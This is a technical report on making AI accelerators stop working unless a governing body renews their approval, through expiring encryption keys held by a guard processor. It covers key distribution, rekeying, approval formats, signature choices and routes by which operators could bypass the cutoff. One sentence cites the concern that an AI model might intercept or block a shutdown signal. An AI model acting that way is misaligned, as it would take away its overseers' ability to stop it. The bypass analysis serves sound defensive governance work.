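# Expiring link keys as a way to make AI accelerators depend on renewed approval

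## How an expiring link key can stop an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip for the large parallel calculations that training and running AI models require. The most common kind is the graphics processor (GPU) used in data centres. With expiring link keys, an accelerator sends and receives data only in encrypted form, and a separate security processor holds the keys. The keys expire unless a governing body renews its approval. Once they expire, the accelerator still has power and working circuits, but no usable data can enter or leave it.

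Proposed uses range from making smuggled chips worthless to letting rival states hold each other to limits on AI development. Hardware is a convenient place to apply such rules. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips and that frontier developers need many of them, more than 100,000 in their example.

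### Links, keys and the guard processor

An accelerator can do little alone because it needs instructions and input data from its host computer. In a large training run, it also needs intermediate results from other accelerators, which it must combine with its own before the next step can begin. Any connection that carries this traffic is a link, whether it leads to another accelerator, the host or the wider network. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives rough speeds for NVIDIA's H100 of 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, which joins neighbouring accelerators, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, the standard connection towards the host and the network. Traffic between the chip and its own memory is faster, at about 3 terabytes a second, but that memory sits next to the processor and does not count as a link.

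Both ends of a protected link share a temporary secret called the session key. Petrie and Aarne propose using AES-GCM, a standard algorithm that encrypts the data so that only a holder of the key can read it and attaches a short tag that only a holder of the key can compute. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards any message whose tag doesn't match. An accelerator without a current key therefore cannot read what it receives, and its peers discard what it sends. The tag probably matters more than the encryption for cutting off a chip.

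Encrypting this much traffic costs something, though less than one might fear. AES-GCM can prepare most of its work before the data arrives, so the added delay can be close to zero in specialised hardware. For the computing effort, Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte and compare the total with the H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second:

(900 × 10⁹ bytes/s × 75 operations/byte) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations/s) ≈ 3%

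The same calculation gives about 0.5% for all PCIe traffic and 11% for all memory traffic. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits might improve on them.

The operator cannot hold the keys, so the proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) give them to a small security chip, which they call the Guarantee Processor and this report calls the *guard processor*. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) places this chip between the accelerator and everything outside it, and calls for its design to be open to public audit so that rival parties can all trust it. The guard processor acts through an *interlock*, a component that all data and instructions entering the accelerator must pass through. The interlock does the fast encryption, using only the keys that the guard processor allows.

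All of this sits inside a secure enclosure, because an operator with a soldering iron could otherwise wire around the interlock. Some enclosures only leave evidence of tampering for an inspector to find. Others respond to a breach by wiping secrets or destroying the chip, for example by blowing fuses in it. Petrie and Aarne hold that promises about *future* use, such as an expiring key, need the responsive kind. These enclosures are hard to build because they have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip while keeping tools out. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can likely defeat the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

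An approval is a signed message that permits named accelerators to operate for a stated time or amount of use. Many authors call it a licence. The issuer is the body whose signature makes the approval valid, and the term is how long it remains valid. While an approval is in force, the guard processor keeps working session keys in the interlock. If the term ends without a valid successor, the approval lapses and the guard processor deletes those keys. Any copy of a key that the operator still has on the host computer is then useless, because the interlock no longer has the key it needs to check the tags.

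### Why approval runs out instead of someone switching the chip off

A simpler scheme would leave the accelerator running by default and send it an "off" message when needed. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a switch of this type, in which a trusted outside monitor sends an authenticated message that disables or slows the processor.

Petrie (2025) observes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send a shutdown signal to chips that are in unknown locations, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. A smuggler would arrange these conditions. Ma and Forzani (2026) acknowledge in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that even in a known data centre, a human attacker or an AI model might intercept or block the signal.

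Petrie proposes what he calls a deadman's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The chip works only if it has recently received authorisation, so anyone who blocks the channel loses the use of the chip. To stop a chip, the issuer only has to stop signing authorisations for it, and doesn't have to find the chip or even know that it is missing.

An issuer cannot stop an accelerator at once, because the current approval has to run out first. The guard processor also cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken cable or a lost message, so a compliant operator can lose the use of its accelerators by accident.

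### From operating licences to flexHEG

The line of proposals starts in January 2024 with *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check for up-to-date firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) and, where rules required one, for an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The chip would not run if either check failed. The report likens this to the product licences that unlock commercial software, and estimates that the development work would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years.

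Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, developed a similar idea the same year under the name offline licensing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in their version, a GPU with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its performance. Kulp and colleagues also described the Fixed Set, which allows fast communication only within a pre-authorised group of chips. So by 2024 they had described both an expiring licence to control whether a chip may run and a way to restrict which chips it may communicate with, but as separate tools.

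Petrie (2024) describes a minimal version of the mechanism in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. Each licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The firmware checks the signature, records the licence number so that nobody can use the file twice, and counts down the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence. An example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz would use up in just under eight days.

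The flexHEG work moved the control outside the accelerator's firmware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, lists most of the parts: an interlock, a tamper-protected clock, compliance firmware renewed by periodic broadcasts, and a requirement that computations of a certain size have an unexpired licence. Two passages in the follow-up reports of April 2025 matter most for expiring link keys.

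One passage describes how accelerators form an encrypted cluster. Before exchanging session keys, each guard processor can ask an outside governance system for permission to send data to a list of others, "and optionally for any bandwidth or time limits". The other passage, in a different chapter of the same report, describes a way to force operators to install updated rules. The guard processor requires a periodic licence and can block use of the accelerator if it has run too long without one, as measured by a secure clock or a cycle counter.

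Petrie and Aarne do not connect expiring keys to licences. Their passage on keys does not specify what happens when a time limit runs out, and their passage on licences does not explain how the guard processor physically prevents use. O'Gara and colleagues also treat encrypted connections and offline licensing as separate mechanisms. It would be a small step to combine them by having the licence's term set the time limit on the keys, so that losing the keys stops the accelerator. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published or built such a design. The parts have been described since 2025, but how they would work together has to be inferred.

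### Where each design stops the chip

All these schemes rely on a signed permission that expires, but they differ in what physically stops working when it does. Petrie's 2025 design is the most radical. It spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the accelerator, each of which needs its own licence and controls a modest but essential function.

| | Firmware meter (2024) | Security blocks on the chip (2025) | Expiring link keys |
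|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | All computation, on the firmware's command | Many small functions, such as addition or the routing of data | Traffic in and out; the arithmetic circuits still work |
| What runs out | An allowance of clock cycles | A separate allowance of operations in each block | The session keys, by clock or cycle counter |
| New hardware | None, if the chip has secure boot, rollback protection and protected memory | A new chip design; 10,000 blocks take up about 0.5% of an H100 | Guard processor, interlock and enclosure, built in or added later |
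| What an attacker must defeat | One firmware check, one meter or one halting mechanism | Most of the blocks, without damaging the logic beside them | The enclosure, or any unguarded route to the accelerator |

The firmware meter is the quickest to deploy and the easiest to attack. The security blocks are the slowest to deploy, because only chips that do not yet exist could contain them, and the hardest to attack, because an attacker would have to disable thousands of separate circuits on every chip. Link keys fall somewhere between the two. Their main advantage is that the interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so a designer does not need the manufacturer's trade secrets and can reuse much of the work for other types of accelerator.

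The weakness is that cutting the links doesn't stop the calculation. An accelerator that has just lost its keys could finish whatever its memory already holds, though it could not deliver the result. This hardly matters for a single chip, but it matters more if the enclosure is large. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures that hold several accelerators, a whole rack or, at the extreme, a data centre, partly because larger ones are quicker to develop. Only data that crosses the enclosure's boundary then needs encryption, so everything inside could keep exchanging data after the keys expire, unless the guard processor also controlled the internal connections.

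### What has to be true of the hardware

The design assumes that the accelerator accepts no unencrypted traffic. Many encrypted systems fall back to unencrypted communication when a key is missing so that they can keep running. If the accelerator did this, the operator would lose privacy when the key expired but keep all the computing power. The interlock therefore has to drop all traffic that fails authentication, and the operator must have no setting that turns this off.

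Existing products assume that the customer wants the encryption and has no reason to evade it. The H100, for example, can encrypt its PCIe traffic as part of confidential computing, a feature that protects a customer's data from other people. In the link-key design, the operator may be the adversary. One lower-overhead variant that Petrie and Aarne mention has the interlock read passing data without encrypting it. That may be good enough for monitoring, but it could not stop an accelerator through key expiry because the link would have no keys.

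The design also assumes that no traffic can bypass the guard processor, which is hard to ensure in the most practical version. Building an interlock into the accelerator takes years, so Petrie and Aarne favour modifying the network interface controller, the replaceable card that connects a server to the data-centre network. These cards already encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second. But NVLink traffic between neighbouring accelerators does not pass through the card, and neither do the instructions that a host computer sends to an accelerator in the same server. If only the network card lost its keys, each server or NVLink-connected rack would be isolated from the others but would keep working. This would stop the largest training runs, but an operator could still run a finished model that fits on one server or rack. Petrie and Aarne do not spell this out, but it follows from where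 the card sits.

### State of development in 2026

The 2024 flexHEG memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The 2025 reports mention a prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power consumption from outside, is not on any data path, and holds no link keys.

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and rated both flexHEG-based claims and hardware off-switches as requiring research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He also wrote that nobody has addressed how much performance would be lost by passing all of an accelerator's traffic through a guard processor. That is a little harsh, given the 3% estimate above, but the estimate covers only the arithmetic of encryption, and no one has measured a real system. In July, Ma and Forzani repeated the view that enforcement mechanisms remain largely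 policy proposals, but they took it from recent feasibility surveys, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Their own contribution, a set of controls that slow a GPU by restricting its memory system, exists in simulation. Forzani's "off"-message switch has got as far as verified chip-design code for two small GPU platforms. In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described the CNAS operating licence as a proposal.

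The closest thing to a working example comes from a different field. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) puts a gate between the processor and the accelerator on a small programmable chip of the kind used in embedded devices. A separate authority cryptographically seals each approved job. The gate checks the whole job, uses up the approval so that nobody can submit it again, and only then writes the job's 12 settings into the accelerator. In a test on hardware running a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs, stopped all 14,700 that had been altered or sent twice, and delayed the start of each job by about ten microseconds.

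This is decent evidence that a designer can make a guarded route the only route, at least for commands on a small device. It is weaker evidence about link keys, because WADJET's approvals have no expiry date and the gate guards only the commands, while the bulk data travels to and from memory by other connections. El-Hadedy also leaves physical attacks out of scope and assumes that untrusted software cannot reset or reconfigure the chip. An interlock for a data-centre accelerator would have to handle hundreds of gigabytes a second, and its owner might want to break it.

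Encryption between accelerators, however, may be adopted for other reasons. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists it among the measures that AI developers need against data theft, and notes that current commercial accelerators fall short of its requirements and that their makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a cluster with programmable network cards that are already on sale. The method would let an inspector verify what a cluster had done, but could not cut the cluster off.

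Whether anyone will build the interlock into an accelerator depends largely on the manufacturers, and NVIDIA has publicly opposed hardwired kill switches as "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Time is also a constraint. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They roughly estimate that integrated hardware would displace unguarded chips at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work, which means between mid-2030 and late 2034 if work started in December 2026.

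## Issuing, renewing and replacing the keys

An encryption key works for as long as somebody has a copy. A designer therefore has to decide who creates each key, who gets a copy, and how a replacement arrives before the guard processor erases the old one. Petrie and Aarne outline the first exchange of keys, and existing link-security standards include most of the mechanisms for replacing keys, but the rules for combining the two have to be inferred.

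### How keys reach the encryption engines

Petrie and Aarne's protocol, which they call encrypted cluster formation, has seven steps. The example here is a rack of 72 accelerators, the number in NVIDIA's NVL72, in which each accelerator sends data to all the others.

1. The operator declares the network as a directed graph, which is a list of which device will send to which. With 72 accelerators it has 72 × 71 = 5,112 entries.
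2. Each guard processor reads the graph and lists the devices it needs to send to, in this case 71.
3. The guard processor obtains the public keys of those devices. In the approval version, it asks an outside governance system for permission and can also ask for a bandwidth or time limit. The governance system returns an approval certificate along with the public keys. In the decentralised version, the guard processor reads the public keys from a local table, which would typically come from the manufacturer.
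4. The guard processor generates a random session key and loads it into the engine that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each receiver's public key and sends out the 71 copies.
6. Each receiver decrypts the session keys sent to it. It can also check that it has approval to communicate with their senders.
7. The receiver loads the approved keys into the engine that decrypts incoming data.

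Every accelerator ends up with one key for sending and 71 for receiving.

Only the approval version has a time limit, which is introduced at step 3. The local table only matches devices to public keys, so a cluster formed from it would never expire unless the guard processor also held a separate licence. The later steps do not mention the limit, so the guard processor must store an end time with every key it loads for the limit to have any effect there. The simplest rule is that a sender's key expires with the sender's approval, and a receiver erases its copy when either its own approval or the sender's expires. The receiver needs the sender's certificate to get the end date of the sender's approval, so the check in step 6, which Petrie and Aarne make optional, would have to be compulsory.

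The outline also leaves out how a receiver verifies who sent it a key. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, so step 5 alone doesn't show whether the key came from an approved accelerator or the operator's laptop. A working protocol would need the sender to sign its message, or both ends to authenticate each other first.

Some network switches speed up training by adding together intermediate results that pass through them, but they can't do this with encrypted data. Petrie and Aarne would make these switches full members of the cluster, with guard processors that decrypt the data and encrypt the result. The switches would then presumably need their own approvals, and a whole rack could stop if one switch's approval lapsed.

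### What an approval has to contain

No one has published a format for the approval certificate. The fields below are based on the requirements stated in the flexHEG and licensing proposals, plus a few that those proposals imply.

| Field | Fault it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | One approval running many accelerators | Licensing proposals |
| Nonce or serial number | Reuse of an old approval | Petrie |
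| Start time | Use of next month's approval to cover a month the issuer has refused | Inferred; standard in website certificates |
| End time or usage allowance | Operation without renewal | Petrie and Aarne; Petrie |
| Permitted peers, perhaps with a bandwidth limit | Use of approved accelerators in a cluster the issuer has not approved | Petrie and Aarne |
| Minimum firmware version | Continued use of outdated rules or firmware with a known flaw | Petrie and Aarne |
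| Message type | A signature on some other document passing as an approval | Inferred |
| Signatures, with the identity of each signer | Forgery, or one signer counting twice | Petrie and Aarne |

The device identity is useful only if the operator cannot copy it to another chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for the manufacturer to fuse identity keys into the accelerator, and for key storage that the host computer cannot read. A guard processor could use the same arrangement.

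If renewal uses a nonce rather than a serial number, the accelerator's security circuit generates a random number and sends it to the issuer, who signs an approval valid only with that number. According to Petrie, the chance that a 128-bit nonce will match an earlier one is negligible. A million chips with a thousand security blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.65 × 10¹² licences, which puts the chance of a match at about 10⁻²⁶. A design with one guard processor per accelerator would use far fewer licences. The weak point is the random number generator, because an operator who could bias it might make it repeat a number.

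A serial number avoids this, but the device has to store a record of the numbers it has used. Petrie suggests recording them in antifuses, memory bits that a circuit can write only once, and estimates that 2,000 would be enough for daily licences over five years. But writing an antifuse takes a high voltage, and Petrie notes that an attacker might be able to disable the voltage source.

Serial numbers also let the issuer sign approvals long before anyone needs them. This helps sites without a network connection, but the issuer cannot withhold approvals it has already handed over. With a nonce, the issuer has to wait for a request before signing, but the device can verify that the issuer signed the approval after the request. This is useful when the operator might tamper with the clock.

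The list of peers could become unwieldy in a large cluster. If each identity takes 32 bytes, a list of 100,000 accelerators takes 3.2 megabytes, and sending it to all of them takes 320 gigabytes per renewal. The issuer could instead sign a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters an entry. Replacing broken accelerators is a harder problem. If the approval specifies an exact graph, the operator needs a new approval from the issuer to replace even one. Approving a pool that includes spares would be more practical, but the issuer would know less about what the operator has connected.

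### Approval and cryptography set different limits

A guard processor replaces a key either because the approval behind it is about to end or because AES-GCM becomes less safe as one key protects more data. The second reason would apply even if nobody were trying to govern the accelerator, and on a fast link it requires a new key much sooner.

AES-GCM combines the key with a number called the initialisation vector (IV), which must be different for each message. If two messages use the same IV and key, an attacker can learn enough to forge authentication tags. Special Publication 800-38D (2007) from NIST, the US standards agency, allows a sender that picks IVs at random to encrypt at most 2³² messages with one key, because random numbers eventually repeat. It lets a sender that counts upwards continue until the counter runs out.

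The H100's NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes a second covers both directions, so the key for outgoing data protects about 450. If the accelerator encrypts each 256-byte packet as a separate message, random IVs last for:

(2³² messages × 256 bytes) ÷ (450 × 10⁹ bytes/s) ≈ 2.4 seconds

A 64-bit counter would last 332 years at the same rate, so a fast link should use one. PCIe link encryption already allows for this. In *IDE_KM*, documentation from the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance, the key-programming command takes a 256-bit key and a 64-bit starting value for the IV.

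The total amount of data encrypted under one key matters too. With a fixed key, AES never turns two different input blocks into the same output block, whereas truly random output would occasionally repeat. After enough data, the lack of repeats gives an eavesdropper a slight statistical advantage, of at most about σ²/2¹²⁹ after σ blocks of 16 bytes. NIST's document sets no general limit on this total, but the specification for TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures websites, sets a very cautious limit of about 390 gigabytes.

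| Limit on one key | NVLink, 450 GB/s out, 256-byte packets | Network card, 100 GB/s out, 4,096-byte packets |
|---|---|---|
| 2³² messages (NIST, random IVs) | 2.4 seconds | 2.9 minutes |
| 2⁶⁴ messages (64-bit counter) | 332 years | about 24,000 years |
| 390 gigabytes (TLS 1.3) | 0.9 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| 6.4 petabytes (attacker's advantage of 1 in 2³²) | 3.9 hours | 17.7 hours |

The last row seems a reasonable target. At that point, the eavesdropper gains a tiny chance of telling encrypted data from noise, which does not reveal the key or help to revive a lapsed accelerator. Approvals would last much longer than these keys. Petrie considers daily licences, while Petrie and Aarne mention three months as an example. Over 90 days, an accelerator that rekeyed every 3.9 hours would do so about 550 times, far too often to involve the issuer each time.

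Routine rekeying can add very little overhead, because both ends can derive the next secret by applying the same one-way function to the current one, without sending any key material. TLS 1.3 has a built-in key update of this kind. According to a draft extension by the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, this update adds no fresh randomness, so it gives no protection once an attacker has the current secret.

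If the group renewed its keys with the one-way function, a lapsed guard processor that had secretly kept the old secret could calculate all the later ones. The function is therefore fine for routine rekeying, provided that the new key inherits the old key's end time. Excluding a lapsed member requires new random keys, so the group has to repeat steps 3 to 7 without it.

If everyone's approval is renewed on time, the guard processors could keep their keys and just extend the end times. This avoids 5,112 key deliveries and any risk of disrupting traffic. Fresh keys would be better if a member has dropped out, or at long intervals in case a key has been stolen unnoticed.

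### Replacing a key without dropping traffic

A training run could fail if its links stopped carrying data during every key change. Link-security standards avoid this by having devices install the new key before they retire the old one.

PCIe is a good model because it already encrypts connections to accelerators. According to the online tutorial *PCIe Security*, the two ends first authenticate the device and open a secure session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard way for hardware components to identify themselves and exchange keys. They then send the link keys through that session and install them in the hardware at both ends. The encryption can cover one physical link or run end to end through the switches in between. End-to-end encryption suits expiring keys better because ordinary switches then don't need keys.

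Each direction of a PCIe connection has two key sets. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, a short prefix on every encrypted packet includes a bit, called the K bit, that identifies the set in use. The receiver can therefore handle packets encrypted with either set while the link switches from one to the other.

The receiver should switch to the new keys before the transmitter does, because otherwise packets could arrive before the receiver is ready to decrypt them. The CXL Consortium's *Compliance Chapter Updates for TSP ECN* (2024) contains a test that follows this order for CXL, a related standard for connecting processors, memory and accelerators. While traffic is flowing, the test software programs new keys into both ends of the link, tells the receiver to start using them, waits for confirmation, and then tells the transmitter to do the same. A device passes if the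 traffic continues without encryption errors.

In the CXL test, the host software or a key-management agent gives these commands. A link-key design would have to take that power away from the host, because the host belongs to the operator. The guard processors would need to be the only components able to load a key or select a key set.

With 72 accelerators, each sender has to wait for 71 receivers, and a broken one might never respond. In the IEEE 802.1X key agreement protocol for MACsec, which encrypts Ethernet traffic, each member announces itself every two seconds, and the others stop counting it as live after six seconds of silence. The member that distributes the keys starts sending with a new one only when all live members are ready to receive it. Members then keep the old key for another three seconds to decrypt packets that are still on their way. With this approach, one failed accelerator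 would delay the change by several seconds but couldn't block it.

IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic, adds a good rule about when to start. Its 2005 architecture document, RFC 4301, gives each key a soft and a hard lifetime. The soft lifetime prompts the device to set up a replacement, and the hard lifetime destroys the key. Either can be an amount of time or a number of bytes. The document also requires a setting for whether an expired key should be replaced or the connection closed, and this maps neatly onto the two kinds of limit:

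- The data limit is for cryptographic safety. At the soft limit, perhaps after three hours on NVLink, the guard processors create the next key themselves.
- The time limit comes from the approval. At the soft limit, the guard processor asks the issuer for renewal. At the hard limit it erases the key, whether or not it has a replacement.

The three-second overlap from MACsec has to fit inside the approval's term. Otherwise it would allow the link to be used for slightly longer than was approved. Guard processors should also start routine key changes at slightly different times, as IPsec's key exchange protocol recommends, so that 72 of them don't start at once.

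DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) already includes some of the necessary commands, with messages to exchange keys, update them, send a heartbeat and end a session. The expiry time still has to come from a signed approval, because a heartbeat only proves that the other end is still running. Each end closes the session if it receives nothing for twice the agreed period, but two smuggled accelerators could keep exchanging heartbeats indefinitely. The guard processor would also have to erase the link keys when a session closed, since they are held in separate encryption hardware.

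### Removing one accelerator from a group of 72

Suppose one accelerator's approval lapses and the other 71 get theirs renewed. The lapsed accelerator has its own sending key and copies of the other 71 keys. Each of the other accelerators has a copy of the lapsed accelerator's key and can stop accepting its traffic by erasing that copy.

This is not enough if an attacker has broken into the lapsed guard processor. The attacker could still use its copies of the other 71 keys to decrypt whatever those accelerators send. The attacker could also impersonate those accelerators, because AES-GCM uses the same key to create and check an authentication tag. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this weakness, but they chose one key per sender because AI workloads often send the same data to many receivers, and the sender then has to encrypt it only once. To limit impersonation, they suggest that each sender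 occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of its recent traffic.

The group therefore has to trust the lapsed guard processor to erase its copies, or replace all 71 keys. Replacement means that each of the 71 remaining senders delivers a new key to 70 receivers:

71 × 70 = 4,970 encrypted deliveries

The work is small because each guard processor makes only 70 of the deliveries. If each delivery took a millisecond, which is a guess for a small security chip, the whole change would take less than a tenth of a second. With ML-KEM-1024, a key-exchange algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers, the messages would total about 8 megabytes. A rack of 72 can therefore make the change whenever a member drops out.

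Larger groups are a problem because the number of deliveries grows with the square of the membership. In a group of 10,000 where every member communicates with every other, removing one member takes about 100 million deliveries, or 10,000 for each guard processor. Petrie and Aarne expect the public-key work to become significant in very large clusters of this kind. Most training runs connect each accelerator directly to far fewer peers, so this is close to a worst case.

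Key trees reduce the work of replacing keys when a member is removed from a group. The best-known version is the logical key hierarchy, which Wallner, Harder and Agee described in RFC 2627 (1999) for sending encrypted data to large audiences. Each member is a leaf of a binary tree and knows every key on the path from its leaf to the root. The key at the root is the group key. To remove a member, a manager replaces every key on that member's path and encrypts each new key with the keys of the two branches below it. The removed member has no key that can decrypt the new group key.

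A balanced tree with 72 leaves is six or seven levels deep, so removing one member takes 11 or 13 encrypted messages. Removing one from a group of 10,000 takes at most 27. Each guard processor could then calculate every sending key from the new group key and the sender's identity.

| Way of removing one member of 72 | Encrypted messages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the lapsed guard processor to erase its keys | 0 | Fails if someone has compromised it |
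| Use a separate key for each sender and receiver | 0, as the others just erase theirs | A sender may have to encrypt the same data 71 times |
| Replace each sender's key | 4,970 | Grows with the square of the group |
| Logical key hierarchy | 11 or 13 | A member that misses an update can't follow later ones |
| Subset difference | 1 | Each member has to store about 30 secrets |

The subset-difference method, which Naor, Naor and Lotspiech published in 2001, lets members miss updates and still read later ones. Each member receives a fixed set of secrets at the start, which lets the manager encrypt a message that everyone except the removed members can read. An accelerator that was switched off for a month could read the latest message without having seen the earlier ones. The message grows with the number of removed members, by at most two encrypted keys per removal.

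Both tree methods have a security drawback that the message counts don't reflect. If all the sending keys come from one group key, a single compromised guard processor exposes the traffic of the whole group. This makes no difference in the 72-accelerator example, where every member already has every key. It matters in a sparse cluster, where a compromise under Petrie and Aarne's original protocol would expose only the accelerators that send to the compromised one.

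For a single rack, it is probably best for the lapsed guard processor to erase its keys immediately and for the others to replace theirs. Erasure stops an honest device on time, and replacement protects the group from a compromised one. Only the enclosure protects against a set of compromised guard processors forming their own cluster.

### Signatures that must last as long as the hardware

The scheme depends on the issuer's signature. If an attacker could forge it, every accelerator that trusted it could run indefinitely, and the issuer might not notice. A broken key exchange would expose traffic and might let an outsider into the cluster, but it would be a less serious threat to the scheme because the interlocks would still erase their keys at the end of the term.

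Petrie's main off-switch design checks licences with ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. It needs only about 9,000 logic gates and stores no secrets on the chip. The issuer's public key is wired permanently into the circuit, so an operator can't swap it, but nobody else can replace the key or the algorithm either.

This became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and are not affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing.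 His advice covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". If he is right, the affected algorithms include ECDSA.

Three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency issued an advisory that told organisations to triage equipment they cannot patch and stressed that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An accelerator with ECDSA wired into it could not be patched to use another algorithm. If it went on sale in 2030 and lasted five years, its signatures would have to remain secure until 2035. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, so a new design that relied on ECDSA alone would be hard to justify.

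The main alternatives differ in their mathematics and in how much data they need:

| Algorithm | Security rests on | Public key | Signature | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Quantum computers, and perhaps the 2026 findings |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Less certain in the long run after new results in 2026 |
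| SLH-DSA-256s | Hash functions | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes | Large signatures and slow signing |
| LMS, tree height 20 | Hash functions | About 60 bytes | About 1,800 bytes | About a million signatures per key, and no room for mistakes in tracking them |

ML-DSA is the usual choice, but its mathematics also came under scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, judged that the attack would need vastly more computation than earlier ones, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the results don't break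 lattice cryptography. But according to Otto, Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. These results are unrelated to the weaknesses in the December statement.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a newer post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK. Anthropic also found a new attack on AES with a reduced number of rounds, but not on the full AES that would protect the links.

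Hash-based signatures look like the safest option for anything that nobody can change after manufacture, because their security depends only on the hash function being secure. They are large, which makes them awkward for websites but hardly matters here, since sending a separate SLH-DSA signature to each of 100,000 accelerators would take about 3 gigabytes per renewal.

LMS has smaller signatures than SLH-DSA but is easier to misuse. Each signature uses up a one-time key, and using the same key twice can allow forgeries. Daily approvals for 100,000 accelerators would exhaust a million signatures in under 11 days, though the issuer could avoid this by combining each day's approvals in a hash tree and signing only the root. Backups are a harder problem. Petrie recommends keeping several copies of the issuer's keys in different places, because losing them all would permanently disable every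 chip. But an issuer that restored an old copy of an LMS key might reuse one-time keys without realising it. SLH-DSA seems the better fit because it doesn't have this problem.

CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making each one easy to replace. A guard processor could follow this advice by accepting an approval only if it had valid ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures, so an attacker would have to break both schemes. The advice is easier to follow with a guard processor than in Petrie's design, because a guard processor runs updatable firmware, while his security blocks are fixed circuits.

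However, updates only help if they arrive in time. The guard processor checks a signature before accepting new firmware. If that signature uses a broken algorithm, an attacker can install firmware that ignores expiry. The code that checks firmware at start-up therefore needs a post-quantum signature from the beginning. After any change of algorithm, the minimum version number in the approval has to rise so that operators can't keep the old firmware.

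Petrie also suggests fallbacks that avoid public-key cryptography. In one, the issuer and the chip share a secret AES key. Anyone who can check an approval made with that key can also forge one, which would be a problem if rival states shared control.

The other fallback uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret random bits on the chip and gives the issuer a copy. For each monthly renewal, the chip requests 50 bits at random positions. After five years and about 100 renewals, an eavesdropper who had recorded every answer would know at most half the bits and still have to guess about 25 of the 50 requested. At one attempt a second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take 388 days.

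## What happens when approval lapses, and how operation resumes

When an approval lapses, the guard processor erases the session keys and the interlock drops the traffic it can no longer authenticate. Whether the accelerator then loses all input and output depends on which links have an interlock, and the version that would be quickest to build leaves several routes open.

### How far the cutoff reaches

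NVIDIA's NVL72 rack is a good test case because it contains most kinds of link. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, each tray holds four accelerators, two host processors and four network cards. The network cards connect to the back-end network, which joins racks for training. NVLink cables run to switches that connect all 72 accelerators in the rack. A separate front-end network connects to the internet and shared storage, and a third network lets staff monitor the machines. Each tray also has eight drive slots.

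If the guard processor controls only the back-end network cards, the racks could still reach each other, their storage and their users through the front-end network after a lapse. A guard on the network cards therefore has to cover both networks, and the operator must not be able to plug an unguarded card into a spare slot.

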